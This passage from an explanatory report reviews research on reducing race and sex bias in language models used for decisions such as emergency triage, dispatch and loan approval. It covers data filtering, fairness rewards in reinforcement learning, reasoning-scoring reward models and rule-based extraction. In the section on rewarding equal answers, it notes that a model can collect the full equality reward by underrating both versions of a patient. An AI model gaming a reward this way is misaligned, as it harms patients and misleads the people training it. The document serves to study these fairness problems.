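4. The smaller model trains on the rest.

The filter uses *semantic entropy*, which measures uncertainty about meaning by grouping wordings that imply one another and checking how widely the probability spreads across the groups. Parihar and colleagues tested five models, the newest being Llama 3.2 1B, and report less gender bias than with plain swapping and no loss of language ability. Their bias tests used stereotyped sentences and tasks such as guessing a person's occupation, but did not include triage.

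The method addresses awkward text but not medical errors. A clear sentence about a pregnant man could pass the filter, because the filter measures confusion rather than accuracy. The extra context is also a risk, because adding even a plausible symptom changes the clinical case. A hospital would have to forbid new clinical facts, exclude cases in which sex affects the diagnosis, and have clinicians check whether each kind of label still applies after the swap.

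### Rewarding equal answers

A developer can reward a model for treating the original and swapped versions of a case alike, instead of adding swapped cases to the data. Demir and colleagues tested this in October 2026 with *reinforcement learning*, in which a model writes several answers to each prompt, a second model (the *reward model*) scores them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. The reward model is trained on people's preferences between answers.

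The researchers built 2,582 pairs of prompts that differed only in whether a person was Black or white, or female or male. In 1,737 pairs the answers should be equivalent, in 379 they should differ, and in 466 either is acceptable. The researchers first fine-tuned Qwen3-4B-Base, a small pretrained model, on 10,000 prompts that mentioned no people.

The reward model was part of the problem because it gave slightly higher scores to answers written for the kind of person in the prompt, which trains the language model to tailor its answers to race and sex. It also gave an identical answer a higher score when the prompt described a white person rather than a Black one in 69.0% of comparisons, and a man rather than a woman in 73.8%. A constant preference of this kind does no harm in their training method, which compares only answers to the same prompt.

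Two simple corrections failed. When Demir and colleagues pushed the model towards the same next-word probabilities for both prompts, its longer answers still diverged. Asked about saving money, it told a white user that race made no difference and referred a Black user to Black-led institutions. Averaging an answer's scores under the two prompts failed because it can favour unequal answers. An answer that scores 10 for one person and 2 for the other averages 6, so it beats an answer that scores 5 for both.

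The most successful version rewrites each answer for the other person before comparing scores. For a pair with a woman and a man, training reduces

½ × (average score of answers written for her − average score of his answers, rewritten for her)²

plus the same quantity with the roles reversed. Because the reward model scores both sets under the same prompt, any preference it has for that prompt cancels out.

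Ordinary reinforcement learning made answers more helpful but widened the differences between groups. It ended with the largest gap of any method on DiscrimEval, a set of yes-or-no decisions such as whether to approve a loan. All four corrections slowed the growth of that gap, but none prevented it. When training also included pairs that call for different answers, the final gap was as large as it was without any correction.

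General quality fell only slightly, since every method earned similar rewards on prompts that mentioned no group. But in the mixed training, the model with the best correction answered fewer questions correctly when different treatment was appropriate. Doubling the correction's strength reduced the DiscrimEval gap further but lowered the reward and the quality of open-ended answers. Those quality ratings are noisy because the three language models that gave them agreed only modestly (0.26 on the equal-answer pairs, where 1 is perfect agreement).

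A hospital that used this method would have to make a medical judgement about which pairs should get equal answers. It would also need accurate labels, because a model can earn the full reward for equality by underrating both versions of a patient.

Another approach is to correct the reward model before using it. In *Fairness Aware Reward Optimization*, Choi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2026) train reward models under a fairness constraint, such as equal error rates across groups or answers that stay the same when the group changes. They report less bias in several language models with equal or better quality, but they also prove a trade-off between accuracy and fairness. The developer still has to choose a fairness standard, and the standards conflict when base rates differ between groups.

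### Scoring the reasoning

A *fairness reward model* scores another model's reasoning while that model is in use, without retraining it. Hall and colleagues built one in July 2025. They had four Llama models reason through 4,395 questions from a bias test, which produced 255,000 reasoning steps. GPT-4o mini labeled each step as biased or unbiased, and the team trained a small model to predict those labels.

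For a new case, a language model writes 32 separate lines of reasoning, each ending in an answer. The fairness model scores every step from 0 to 1 and averages them into a score *r* for each line. The answers then vote, with weights proportional to

exp(*r*/*τ*)

The setting *τ* controls how much fairness affects the weight given to each line of reasoning. In one COMPAS case, a line that treated race as neutral scored 0.931 and one that cited the defendant's race as a risk factor scored 0.699. With *τ* = 0.2, the neutral line got about 3.2 times as much weight as the other. With a very small *τ*, the highest-scoring line gets almost all the weight.

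Besides narrowing the racial gap in false alarms on COMPAS, the method reduced gaps by up to 40% in judging whether online comments were toxic and by more than 20% in identifying people's occupations from their biographies. Accuracy did not fall significantly on any of these tasks, and it rose by about four percentage points on the toxic comments task. But the gap in error rates for comments about Christians and Muslims remained very large, falling by only a little more than 10 percentage points from a starting level above 60.

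The results were more mixed with Mistral 7B, whose reasoning had not been in the training data. On COMPAS, the overall gap in error rates shrank, but the gap in sensitivity was wider than with a simple vote. On biographies, the method kept most of the accuracy gained from repeated sampling.

The scoring model's accuracy depends on the marks it learned from, which came from GPT-4o mini. In a sample of steps, GPT-4o mini agreed with human judges 75% of the time, while the judges agreed with one another 88% of the time. GPT-4o mini also tended to mark a step as biased just because it mentioned a group. In one COMPAS case, a line of reasoning that mentioned a racial statistic but relied on other facts scored 0.744, and one that used race in its conclusion scored 0.745.

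A larger problem for dispatch is that the method scores only what a model writes, so it would miss a model that rates callers who speak one dialect as less urgent without mentioning the dialect. Writing 32 lines of reasoning also takes computing power and perhaps time that an emergency centre doesn't have. The method suits decisions such as housing applications better.

### Whether correction has to start in pretraining

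Yahia and colleagues conclude from their checkpoint study that effective correction has to happen during pretraining, because stereotypes form early and largely survive later training. *BiasGRPO* (2026) argues that filtering the data is often insufficient or fails to carry over from one task to another, and proposes training on preferences about bias after pretraining instead.

The checkpoint study's evidence is narrower than its conclusion. It examined ordinary post-training, which does not mainly aim to remove bias, so the stereotypes that remained don't show that targeted training would fail. The study also found no reliable correction in pretraining, since changing the text raised some bias scores and lowered others. It measured bias by which of two sentences a model assigns the higher probability.

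*BiasFreeBench* (2025) measured bias in what models write to users, and its results are more favourable to later correction. Training on comparisons between safe and unsafe answers usually reduced bias more than training on safe answers alone. Both methods barely changed scores on tests of reading, reasoning and truthfulness. A third method, which rewarded helpfulness and limited harm, often made the answers more biased. The paper suggests that rewarding helpfulness made models too decisive, so they answered when they should have said they could not tell.

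Both findings can be true, because a model may keep an association but learn not to express it in the situations its training covered. Emergency services need to know whether the association affects decisions in situations the training did not cover, such as a call in an unfamiliar dialect, but neither study tested this.

Demir and colleagues' results complicate the case for correcting pretraining data. Their starting model, trained on ordinary pretraining text, treated the two versions of a prompt much more alike before reinforcement learning than after. Some of the bias in a finished model therefore seems to arise late in training, or at least become visible then, and correcting the pretraining text would not repair a skewed reward model. *From Fallback to Frontline* (2026) also found that post-trained models showed more systematic error but much less random variation than pretrained models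 when estimating human judgements. It calls this "soft evidence" because the experiment could not isolate the cause.

The closest result on a real decision task supports correcting a model after its initial training. In the audit by Aljohani and colleagues, fine-tuning on triage cases made a model much less sensitive to added phrases, but this does not show that the model's ratings matched what the children needed.

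A developer could test the two positions by pretraining one model on ordinary text and another on corrected text, then giving a copy of each the same targeted post-training. Comparing all four models on emergency calls, including calls in dialects and situations absent from the post-training, would show how much each correction adds. Hospitals and dispatch centres that use a commercial model can only correct its later stages or choose another model.

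### Corrections that leave the model alone

*Hiding the group* takes little effort, and it nearly eliminated one model's flips in the triage audit by Young and Matthews. The main problem is that other details still reveal the group, and the model loses facts it may need, such as a patient's age.

*Fairness instructions* take even less effort, but their effects are unpredictable. In that audit, the same sentence helped one model and made another far less consistent. In the experiments by Hall and colleagues, telling the model to avoid biased reasoning sometimes narrowed the gaps but substantially reduced accuracy.

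*Separate thresholds* give each group its own cut-off. If a model scores one group 0.2 standard deviations too low, as in the earlier aid example, lowering that group's cut-off by the same amount would exactly compensate. But the agency has to know every applicant's group and the size of the error, which requires trustworthy data on outcomes. Separate thresholds may also be illegal. In American hiring, federal law has banned different cut-off scores by race or sex since 1991.

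*Human review* fails mainly because reviewers see the model's answer first and tend to accept it. They also spend their time on cases the model has flagged, so they may never see a patient it wrongly rated as safe. A service can reduce both problems by having staff rate a random sample of cases before they see the model's rating.

A fifth option is to limit what the model decides. In *When Names Change Verdicts*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) had language models extract the relevant facts from a case, then applied fixed rules to reach the decision. Their full test covered 11 models and 3,000 invented cases in ten fields, including medical triage and criminal sentencing. Across the nine models tested this way, the method cut the flip rate by a median of 49%, and Kimi K2.5's rate fell from 5.5% to zero.

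The approach suits decisions that already follow written rules, such as eligibility for a benefit. It works less well when important evidence is hard to list in advance, such as a caller's hesitation. The rules can also be unfair, and a low flip rate would not reveal this. Rules that use past spending as the measure of need will repeat the hospital program's mistake for every applicant, whatever name is on the form.
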